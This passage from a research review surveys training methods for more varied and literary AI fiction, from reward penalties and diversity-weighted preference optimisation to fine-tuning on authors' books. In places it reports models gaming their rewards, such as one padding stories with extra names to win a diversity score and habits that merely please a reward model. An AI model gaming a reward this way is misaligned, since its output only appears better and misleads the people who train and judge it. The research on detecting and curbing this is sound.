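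Their remedy, Dynalize, adds a critic that looks for such habits while they are forming. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories, each marked as above or below average for its prompt according to the reward model. It looks for a flaw in the above-average stories and writes a description of it. A second check rejects the description if an existing penalty already covers it. A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list, and the reward becomes

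reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty stays on the list until it no longer applies to any of the sampled stories. A story with one listed flaw needs a half-point lead on the reward model's scale to break even with a story that has none. On that scale, a half-point lead means a 62% chance that readers will prefer the story.

At step 10, GLM added a penalty for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchange lines that sound dramatic but contradict each other or go in circles. In its example, one character wants to die and another replies that he is already dead. Later penalties covered garbled text, sentimental epilogues, characters who lecture each other on philosophy, and villains who give up their beliefs after a short speech, often in tears. Another covered a late twist in which the hero's terrible deed turns out to have saved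 many lives.

The last of these seems to exaggerate something readers enjoy. Fein and colleagues found that popular stories on the forum often had a surprising twist, so a reward model trained on those votes should favour twists, and a model trained to score well with it may add one whether or not the story needs it. The circular dialogue makes Heilig's explanation of GPT-5 more plausible, because it suggests that training can reward writing that only sounds deep, even when the judge's preferences don't come from an AI. But GLM detected the dialogue so early that the Qwen model may already have had the habit from its previous training.

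| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Story benchmark at its best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Story benchmark at the end | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The reward model and the benchmark rank the two models' writing in opposite order. Taken at face value, the 1.26-point gap in the first row means that readers should choose the stories written without penalties about 78% of the time. But at the end of training, the model trained with penalties scores 5.7 points higher on the benchmark, out of 100. Stopping the run without penalties at its best point would have recovered 4.1 of those points, although a developer would need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop.

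This benchmark may be unreliable because its judge, GLM 5.2, also wrote the penalties. The stories' scores may have risen mainly because the stories avoided features that GLM scores poorly. In a parallel experiment on replies to counselling patients, Baldo and colleagues had two other AI models repeat the scoring, and their scores also showed the benefit. They report no such check for fiction, and no human readers compared the stories.

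They also tried to repair a reward model instead of adding penalties, using the counselling replies. They trained a new reward model on the roughly 30,000 original pairs plus about 15,000 in which the preferred reply had no known flaws and the other had one. When they trained a model with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and GLM found mostly different flaws. Similarly, when researchers banned the name Elara, models settled on new favourites. Correcting known flaws doesn't prevent a judge from rewarding new ones, so someone has to keep reading the stories while the model trains.

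## Can preference training be changed so that originality survives?

Penalties like Dynalize's discourage a model from repeating known faults. Researchers have also tried to change which good stories a model learns from, so that it still learns from an unusual story when others are slightly more popular. A change in training could make stories more varied by default for everyone, without a prompt such as verbalized sampling.

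### Choosing a different pair

Developers often build preference pairs by taking the best and worst of several responses to a prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO objective and changed only the choice of pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses near the top score become possible winners, and those near the bottom become possible losers. A setting called ρ fixes how near, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
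3. The program picks the rarest of the possible winners and the most common of the possible losers.
4. The model trains on that pair with ordinary DPO.

Suppose a model writes five stories about a man who finds a wallet. Each story gets a quality score from 1 to 10 and a rarity score from 0 to 1, which is its average distance from the other four.

| Story | Quality | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. He returns the wallet and makes a friend | 9 | 0.3 |
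| B. He returns it and gets a reward | 8 | 0.2 |
| C. He posts the cards back one by one, each with a letter | 8 | 0.6 |
| D. He returns it and explains why honesty matters | 3 | 0.2 |
| E. The story breaks off and turns into a list of banks | 1 | 0.7 |

Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer A to E. The scores span 8 points, so with ρ at 25%, DivPO considers stories within 2 points of the highest score (A, B and C) or the lowest (D and E). It then trains the model to prefer C to D. With ρ at 10%, only A and E would qualify, so DivPO would use the same pair as ordinary DPO.

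DivPO gives up a point of quality by preferring C to A. It also doesn't train the model against E, because D is the more common failure. Broken stories are often broken in unique ways, so this rule could give a model too little training against incoherence.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They had it invent people, each with a name, birthplace and job, and then list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the lists were 74.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, including "witness" 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

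The researchers gave each list of words to the original chat model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from it. They didn't train a model to write whole stories this way. The table shows the results for 16 stories per title.

| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
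| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

As ρ increases, variety rises steadily and the score falls. DivPO avoids much of the narrowing that ordinary DPO causes, but no setting beats the original chat model in both columns. The differences in score are small, and no human readers judged whether they matter.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

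Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept the usual pairs but changed how much each one counts. Their version of the DPO loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −average of δ_w × log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Here y_w is the preferred story and y_l the rejected one. Without δ_w, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The new term δ_w, called deviation, measures how much the preferred story differs in meaning, style or both from the other stories for the same prompt. The researchers rescale it so that the most typical story gets a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1.

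For the wallet stories A to E, subtracting the lowest rarity and rescaling gives weights of 0.5, 0, 2, 0 and 2.5. A pair that C wins counts four times as much as a pair that A wins. E has the largest weight but never wins a pair, so the model doesn't learn to write like it. The method rewards rarity only in stories that somebody preferred. Its weakness is that B, which is as good as C, contributes nothing when it wins.

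Chung and colleagues applied the same weight to ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. ORPO's loss has one part that trains the model to imitate the preferred story and another that compares the odds of the two stories. The weight multiplies both parts.

The training data were pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, ranked by readers' votes. In the most successful version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories almost as varied in meaning as those by Reddit users. A reward model trained on the votes scored Llama's stories only slightly below those GPT-4o wrote when asked for variety.

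One prompt was a line of dialogue asking a new king why he is shaking. Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or heir full of doubt, and the fourth was about a newly promoted manager. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These stories are much more varied, but nobody resembling a king appears in the summaries of the second and third, so some of the variety may come from ignoring the prompt.

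Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged that the new model's set had the best story in 68% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o's did in 24%. Against ordinary DPO, the new model was ahead by 50% to 34%, a difference that could be chance, although they found its stories significantly more diverse. To save time they read summaries, which can make an unfinished or badly written story look sound.

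The method also needs several stories per prompt. With at most four, the reward model's scores fell, probably because a larger share of the winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but lost some of the variety.

### Adding novelty and surprise

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, replaced the single weight with a sum:

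weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

The λ values set how much each part counts. Diversity is again the distance from other preferred responses, and quality is a reward model's score. Surprise is how improbable the response is according to another language model. Novelty is how much the average distance in meaning between a response's words differs from what is usual for the prompt. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a response with unusually repetitive ideas can also count as novel.

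The training data may matter as much as the formula. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, each rated by people for creativity. A model trained with ordinary DPO on pairs from this collection scored better than GPT-4o and other chat models on the researchers' automatic measures. Training on ratings of creativity apparently affects a model differently from training on ratings of helpfulness.

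In 320 blind comparisons, people preferred the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise to all four alternatives, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality score made the model slightly less successful. But the task was to complete sentences, so these results are weak evidence about whole stories. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later tested the story writing of a Llama model trained this way. Its plots were more varied than the ordinary chat model's, but an AI judge rated them lower for how well they fitted the prompt, at 3.09 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

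Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe and toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't call for them. Some creativity tests in their data involve coming up with malicious ideas, so those examples may be the cause rather than the new weights. A novelist might welcome a model that writes about cruelty more readily, but not one that adds it at random.

### What happened when others tried these methods

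Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO and two newer methods. Three people rated each set of five stories for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 5, with 30 prompts per method. The distance in the table is the average difference in meaning between stories for the same prompt, which was 0.297 for human-written stories.

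| Training | Complete stories (%) | Distance | Readers' quality rating | Readers' diversity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 72.6 | 0.125 | – | – |
| Weighted DPO | 1.7 | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DQO | 98.3 | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DivLM | 98.5 | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Weighted DPO gave the greatest distance but almost no complete stories. About 60% of its outputs included comments from outside the story, which the model may have copied from the remarks that Reddit authors add for their readers. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used their own selection of Reddit data, so they didn't repeat the original experiment exactly, but their result still makes the earlier judgments based on summaries much less convincing.

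*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes DQO, which scores a group of responses together. It puts the similarities between them in a grid and calculates the grid's determinant, which shrinks as the responses become more alike. For two stories with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − s², so identical stories score 0 and completely different ones score 1. In the test by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, DQO kept quality high but barely increased variety.

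DivLM also scores groups. Its developers first trained Llama's base model on passages from 150 books, then added back 60% of the parameter difference between the original chat and base models. Adding more of this difference made the stories more complete but less varied.

DivLM then uses reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories. Each story gets up to 1 point for following the prompt, reaching an ending and containing no outside comments. If it passes at least two of these three checks, it can earn up to another point for differing from the rest in genre, tone, style and names:

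reward = quality, if quality is below 2/3; otherwise quality + diversity

This rule is safer than rewarding distance alone, but it can still rank an unfinished story above a finished one. An unfinished story with a diversity score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.57, while a finished story with a score of 0.4 gets 1.4. In practice, nearly all the stories were finished. The rule also rewards an even mix of humorous, sombre and neutral stories whatever the prompt, so it can favour a comic version of a child's funeral just because the other versions are sad.

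The model easily exploited an early version of the reward for varied names by adding more names. Each group of ten stories contained an average of 62 different names, compared with 28 for the original model. Capping the benefit of adding names brought the average down to 26 and still reduced repetition.

Distance in meaning poorly predicted how diverse readers found the stories. Weighted DPO had the greatest distance, but readers found DivLM's stories much more diverse. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that stories still converge on a few emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. Measures based on wording or overall meaning can miss this convergence.

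### Letting the base model write some of the words

Another approach combines a base model and a chat model without changing either. In Wang and colleagues' method, called base-aligned collaboration (BACo), the base model writes the next word when its most likely choice has a probability below a threshold, and the chat model writes everything else, including punctuation.

The rule draws from the base model's wider range where many continuations are plausible, and it doesn't reward rarity itself. After "once upon a", the base model is almost certain that "time" comes next, so the chat model continues. After "the stranger's name was", no name is likely to reach a probability threshold of 20%, so the base model continues instead.

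Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.3% over the best alternative that needs no new training, across 22 combinations of diversity and quality measures. Two of their checks suggest that both the switching rule and the base model matter. Choosing between the models at random varied the wording but varied the meaning much less. Using the same rule to switch between two chat models produced almost no benefit.

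Human judges preferred BACo's answers to mixed requests, but its longer stories received only automatic scores. Those stories had more varied turning points and similar quality scores, but the quality score measured how predictable the text was to the chat model, so it favours the typical prose BACo is supposed to avoid.

When Sahu and colleagues tested BACo on stories with four pairs of models, the plots were more varied than the chat model's for two pairs and less varied for the other two. Names didn't become more varied with Llama, where 17.9% of the proper names were unique among stories for the same prompt, compared with 18.1% for the chat model. A different threshold might have worked better, but Wang and colleagues found that relying heavily on the base model can make a story stop too early.

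BACo also requires running two models at once and having access to the base version. This is impractical for most people who want to use a leading company's model, though the company itself could do it.

### Teaching one model when to switch

With CreativeInstruct, Sahu and colleagues try to reproduce BACo's behaviour in a single model. They had BACo write three responses to each of 4,000 writing requests, and put opening and closing tags around the passages that came from the base model. They then trained a chat model on the tagged text with SFT. When the trained model writes a story, it generates the opening tag itself, continues in the looser style it learned to associate with the tag, and then generates the closing tag.

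Asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original Llama chat model began three versions with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The new model opened with a walk down the street, a whispering crowd, and a narrator who can't understand why everyone has forgotten.

The table compares each chat model before and after this training. To measure plot variety, an AI judge reduces each story to a diagram of its characters, places and events, then estimates how much of one diagram would have to change to match another. The prose score comes from a reward model based on human preferences about writing.

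| Model | Plot variety (0–1) | Relevance to prompt (1–5) | Prose score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 → 0.50 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.47 → 0.48 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

In every case, plots became more varied but stories fitted the prompt less well. The strongest model, Qwen3 32B, gained almost no variety, and its prose score fell by more than a point. Its base version isn't public, so Sahu and colleagues trained it on text from the older Qwen2.5 models, which may explain the poor result.

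The tags account for only part of the improvement. Training Llama on the same text without them raised plot variety to 0.52, nearly as high as with them, but the prose scored 5.85 instead of 6.65. Most of Llama's extra variety therefore came from learning to imitate the mixed writing, while the tags seem to have kept the prose quality from dropping.

Three students compared sets of five-sentence stories by the original and retrained Llama models. They judged the retrained model more creative 70.3% of the time and more diverse 57.4% of the time, though the diversity result could be due to chance. They agreed about quality less than chance would predict, so the researchers discarded those ratings. The researchers define creativity as a combination of diversity and quality, so it's hard to know what the students' clear preference on creativity reflects.

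### Larger models and longer stories

Nobody tested any of these methods on a frontier model or a novel. The table shows how far each test of fiction went.

| Method | Who judged the stories | Largest model used for stories | Type of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Reward model | 8B | One paragraph |
| Weighted DPO | Researchers reading summaries; readers in the later test | 8B | Short Reddit-style stories |
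| Creative Preference Optimization | AI judge and reward model, in the later test | 8B | Short stories |
| DivLM | Readers for Llama; automatic measures for Gemma | 9B | Short stories |
| BACo | Automatic measures | 32B, in the later test | Short stories |
| CreativeInstruct | Students for Llama; automatic measures for all models | 32B | Five sentences for the students; up to 512 tokens otherwise |

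Wang and colleagues tested BACo with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but on general chat requests. At the same reward-model score, the two answers were clearly different in 15% of BACo's pairs, compared with 5% to 8% for methods that drew words only from the chat model.

It's unclear whether the methods would work better or worse on a larger model. The results for Qwen3 32B suggest that a stronger chat model can lose more quality. But Shypula and colleagues found that larger base models write much better stories than small ones, so borrowing from a frontier company's base model might reduce quality less than borrowing from Llama's.

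Length is a harder problem for the training methods. Weighted DPO needs several rated stories for each prompt, and people don't write several novels from the same premise. DivPO can use generated stories, but Lanchantin and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt. If each response were a 100,000-word novel, producing one training pair would take 10 million words of fiction and a reward model able to judge whole novels.

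Training on outlines would be much cheaper. Lanchantin and colleagues did something similar when they varied the five words and had the original chat model write the paragraph. A developer could train a model to propose unusual but workable plots, then have it write one novel from the plot a reader or editor likes best. This would address the repeated plots, but the chat model would still write the sentences.

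## Does fine-tuning on good books restore literary quality?

The most direct way to change how a chat model writes is to train it on better writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained 30 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on the works of a different living author, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Sally Rooney. They compared the models' writing with imitations by trained human writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the same experiment with fewer general readers and adds interviews with the writers.

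### Turning novels into training examples

The researchers bought the authors' ebooks and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt, and the researchers then used SFT to train it to turn the description back into the author's text. In one excerpt from Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, the narrator drinks sugary coffee, takes sleeping pills and throws away her dirty underwear instead of washing it. GPT-4o summarised this as a "monotonous and detached lifestyle". The tuned model learns to write specific details like Moshfegh's from flat summaries like this one.

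The fine-tuning data ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tony Tulathimutte, who had only two books available, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. At OpenAI's price of $25 per million tokens, the median cost was about $78 per author.

For the test, each tuned model received a description of a passage that the researchers had left out of its tuning data, and wrote its own version of up to 450 words. It competed with 28 human writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs). The writers and three ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the description, 20 sample excerpts by the author being imitated and notes on that author's style. They imitated 50 authors, including the 30 living ones.

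In one test passage, also by Moshfegh, the narrator watches a recording in which a woman who looks like her lost friend Reva leaps from the World Trade Center. The ordinary GPT-4o ended its version with "And yet, in that leap, she was eternal." The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote, "I wasn't hurt. I didn't feel sad. I just admired her".

### What readers chose

The 28 writers also judged the excerpts, though never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. None of them knew which excerpts came from a model. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt over a human one for writing quality and for closeness to the author's style.

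| Model | Quality: trained writers (%) | Quality: general readers (%) | Style: trained writers (%) | Style: general readers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3 | 50.3 | 16.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o, tuned on the author | 57.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 80.3 |

Fine-tuning tripled the rate at which trained writers preferred GPT-4o's prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon instead count the trained writers' majority verdict on each pair of excerpts, which favoured the AI in 17% of pairs for the three prompted models combined and 62% for the fine-tuned model.

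The odds ratios in the 2025 paper make the preference sound stronger than it was. The paper describes the trained writers' judgments of style as an eightfold preference for the tuned model. That figure divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one:

(0.741 / 0.259) ÷ (0.259 / 0.741) ≈ 8.2

In fact they chose the AI excerpt about 2.9 times as often as the human one.

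No reader compared a tuned excerpt directly with a prompted one, and the prompted models imitated a larger set of authors. The tuned excerpts also had an advantage because the researchers regenerated any that omitted part of the description or copied the original, then had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing. These differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 19% to 58%, so the evidence that tuning improved GPT-4o's prose is strong.

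The evidence that the tuned model wrote better than the trained writers is weaker. The reported margin of error puts the 57.8% figure between 52% and 64%, but it accounts only for differences between readers. There were 30 tuned excerpts, one per author, so a few unusually good ones could have shifted the result. The writers were also paid $75 an excerpt to imitate someone else, so their excerpts are a poor measure of how well they write in their own voices.

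Trained writers and general readers reacted in opposite ways to the ordinary GPT-4o, which helps explain how preference training could produce prose that experts dislike. The trained writers rejected its excerpts about four times in five, while the general readers chose them about three times in five. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would therefore favour the prose that the experts rejected. General readers often said they chose a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences, were "so unbearably long". The general readers also barely agreed with one another, so their average preference hides very different tastes.

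### Was the ability there all along?

The researchers tuned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a chat model that had already gone through OpenAI's post-training. A modest amount of good prose was therefore enough to replace its default style. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the tuned ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change in the experts' preferences to the loss of habits such as clichés, but their own analysis only partly supports this. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a text's detector score and the experts' choices, and the three measured features together accounted for about 25%. These features therefore don't explain most of what the experts disliked about detectable AI prose.

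The small amount of data needed suggests that fine-tuning uncovered an ability GPT-4o already had, rather than teaching it to write well. Two books were enough for it to imitate Tulathimutte competently on quality, where readers chose its excerpt 56% of the time, though they chose it only 18% of the time for style. Across the 30 authors, more tuning data didn't produce better results, but one excerpt per author is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

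*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) offers better evidence. It trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. After tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, models reproduced passages word for word from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. They can't have learned those passages from Murakami, so they must have learned them in pretraining. Tuning on AI-written text led models to reproduce far less. The result shows that tuning on a little human prose can make a chat model produce memorized text that it normally doesn't, though remembering a novel isn't the same as being able to write one. The finding fits Gwern's argument that a chat model's ordinary fiction sets only a lower bound on what the model can do.

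Fine-tuning changed the content GPT-4o would produce as well as its style. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the model's usual polite, safe prose to post-training, and report that the version tuned on Tulathimutte's fiction wrote ribald and somewhat profane prose like his.

These results don't establish that post-training made the original prose bad, because training on Moshfegh should pull any model towards her style, whatever it wrote before. To test that, researchers would need to tune a base model and its chat version on the same books and compare the two before and after tuning. The prompted Claude's 43% with trained writers also complicates the question, because one chat model came much closer to the human writers than another without any tuning on the author.

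### What a short imitation leaves out

The tuned models didn't have to invent their content. The description supplied the characters in the scene, the events in order, and often the narrator's feelings about them. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that turning such a description into literary prose still takes originality, because the writer has to choose every word and sentence structure. That is true of the sentences, but Moshfegh had already thought of a narrator who finds comfort in watching the footage.

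A 450-word passage also doesn't show whether a model can sustain a plot, develop a character over a hundred pages or keep a distinctive voice from becoming tiresome. The short length may even have helped the AI. One of the 21 writers interviewed afterwards said that readers of short pieces without context sometimes respond to whatever seems smoother at first glance.

The experiment also doesn't measure diversity. With one excerpt per author, we can't tell whether the model tuned on Sally Rooney would write ten different scenes or keep repeating one. Thirty models, each tuned on a different author, would give readers more range than one assistant, but each would be imitating an existing writer's voice.

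### Learning from professional editors

An imitation of Rooney is of little use to someone who wants a model to write well in no particular author's voice. Another approach is to show a model how professionals would improve its own drafts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had 18 writers edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, most of them literary fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned nearly all of them to seven kinds of fault:

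- clichés
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- a lack of specific detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tenses

The models had instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so asking for better prose wasn't enough. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

In one example, a woman and her father visit a Japanese restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The editor replaced this stock description with a statement that they have their father-daughter dinner there and have been coming for two years, since her mother died. The change gives the characters a reason to be in the restaurant.

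Edited pairs are useful for training because the two versions have so much in common. In an ordinary preference pair, the responses may differ in plot, length and tone, and both may be bad. Here most of the difference is what a professional thought needed fixing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, turned 1,000 pairs from an enlarged collection into two kinds of example for a reward model:

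| The reward model reads | It predicts | Training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions, in either order | Which one the writer edited | −log P(edited version) |
| One version | The writer's score for it, from 1 to 10 | (predicted score − writer's score)² |

The best version of this reward model matched human judgments 74% of the time, averaged over five collections of paired texts, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, but its accuracy varied widely between collections. In one that paired human writing with AI writing, and where experts preferred the human writing, it was right 99.8% of the time. Pangram scored 100% on the same pairs although it was not trained to judge quality, so recognising AI prose was enough to pick the preferred text. When both texts were by people, the reward model's accuracy fell to 67%. On votes by ordinary chatbot users it was 51%, no better than guessing, which again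 suggests that professional and popular tastes differ.

### What writers thought of the edited prose

For a practical test, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. The models produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, which covered fiction, non-fiction and marketing. The reward model scored the versions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts for each draft, with 1 as the best:

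| Text | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original draft | 2.26 |
| Edited version chosen at random | 2.09 |
| Edited version with the highest score | 1.58 |

Editing alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from choosing well among the edits. An individual writer was more likely to agree with the reward model's choice when the two texts' scores were further apart. Agreement was 55% when the scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

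The researchers themselves say the results are nowhere near expert quality. In their earlier study, too, professionals preferred paragraphs edited by other writers to those edited by a model, though they liked both better than the unedited drafts.

They used the reward model only to choose among finished edits, not to train the model that wrote them. Training would be a harder test of the reward model, because it leaves far more room for reward hacking than choosing among 20 versions.

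The same project offers some evidence on how much a detailed description helps. The researchers retrained a reward model with published MFA writing fixed at 7.5 and paragraphs by famous authors fixed at 10, then used it to score paragraphs that chat models had written from short and long prompts. With about 30 words of guidance, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With 150 to 200 words, the newest models reached about 7.0, while MFA writers given the same detail scored 8.6. Part of the human lead comes from assigning high scores to human writing during retraining, so the newer models' improvement with longer prompts is more informative. It suggests that the detailed descriptions in the imitation experiment made the AI's task considerably easier.

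### Who can train on good books?

Copyright limits who can use these methods, especially tuning on a living author's work. For the imitation experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained legal advice that their academic use of purchased books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and they don't plan to release the models. They argue that the exception shouldn't cover models tuned to imitate a particular author, because the output could compete with that author's books. Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, before any human editing, whereas the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000. The law was unsettled in 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training on authors' books, the judge ruled for Meta but accepted that many competing AI-written books could count as market harm. A developer can reduce the risk by licensing books or by using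 public-domain novels, as some hobbyists do. But Liu and Mireshghallah found that models tuned on public-domain text reproduced about as much memorised copyrighted writing as models tuned on modern authors. In their experiments, models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, so a developer who has the rights to the tuning data could still end up with a model that copies other people's novels.

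## What have AI companies done to train models for literary writing?

Large AI companies can afford to train on far more good prose than academic teams can, but they publish much less about their methods. Between late 2024 and late 2026, OpenAI promised better writing several times and once admitted that it had let the writing get worse. The most detailed public account of training for creative writing comes from a smaller company, Moonshot AI.

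### OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-6

The table shows how OpenAI described the writing of its models when it announced them.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GPT-4o update | "more natural, audience-aware" |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Useful for improving writing, with greater "EQ" |
| March 2025 | Unnamed and unreleased | "good at creative writing" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | "literary depth and rhythm" |
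| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Better technical writing in the Instant version |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | "resonant, imaginative, and immersive prose" |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Easier to read, with fewer bullet points |

The GPT-4o update did well with human judges. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, more than 8,000 votes put it first overall, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a major 'creativity' upgrade*. Panchenko, a technology reporter, gives its score for creative writing as 1402, up from 1365. The site's scores are designed so that a lead of *d* points corresponds to a chance of winning of

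1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 37-point lead means voters would choose the new version over the old one about 55% of the time. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the update, but said in its release notes that it aimed for relevance and readability. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers liked GPT-4o's prose but trained writers mostly rejected it, so a literary editor may not notice an improvement that ordinary voters only slightly prefer.

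GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest chat model when it came out. OpenAI said it came from more pretraining and more post-training, but Lambert wrote on Interconnects that by all reports it was "a rather light fine-tune". If Lambert is right, its prose may be slightly better because post-training changed a very large model less. But size alone might explain the improvement, and OpenAI hasn't released the base model for comparison. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4.5 more slowly than Lambert's account suggests, since paying ChatGPT users could still select it in May 2026, when OpenAI set its retirement for 27 June.

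The March 2025 model is the only one in the table that OpenAI presented mainly as a creative writer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a short story by it on X and wrote that he was "not sure yet how/when it will get released", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI takes aim at authors with a new AI model*. Altman didn't explain in the post how the model was trained, and OpenAI's release notes up to May 2026 don't list it. Sixteen days after the post, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it called more "creative". OpenAI may have used the earlier model's training in that update, but only the timing suggests this.

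OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) names writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. It gives test scores for coding and health, but for writing it only compares samples from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It claims that GPT-5 can sustain unrhymed iambic pentameter, which would have been difficult for early ChatGPT because it tended to rhyme. The announcement then says these abilities help with reports, emails and memos. The main independent evidence against its claim of "literary depth" comes from Heilig's tests, which found that GPT-5's literary prose often made no sense.

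### "I think we just screwed that up"

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Weeks of complaints about its prose followed, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). At a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, someone told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that users found the model's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up." Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected other things. He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

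The complaints were about prose in general, and nobody seems to have measured whether GPT-5.2's fiction got worse. GPT-5.2 scored 57.5% on *AI-ism word frequency*, a test of stock AI words in NC-Bench, which comes from the fiction-software company Novelcrafter. GPT-5.1 scored 49.9% and GPT-5 scored 62.5%, so GPT-5.2's vocabulary doesn't stand out from that of the models before it. Readers who found its prose unwieldy were probably reacting to the sentences or the structure.

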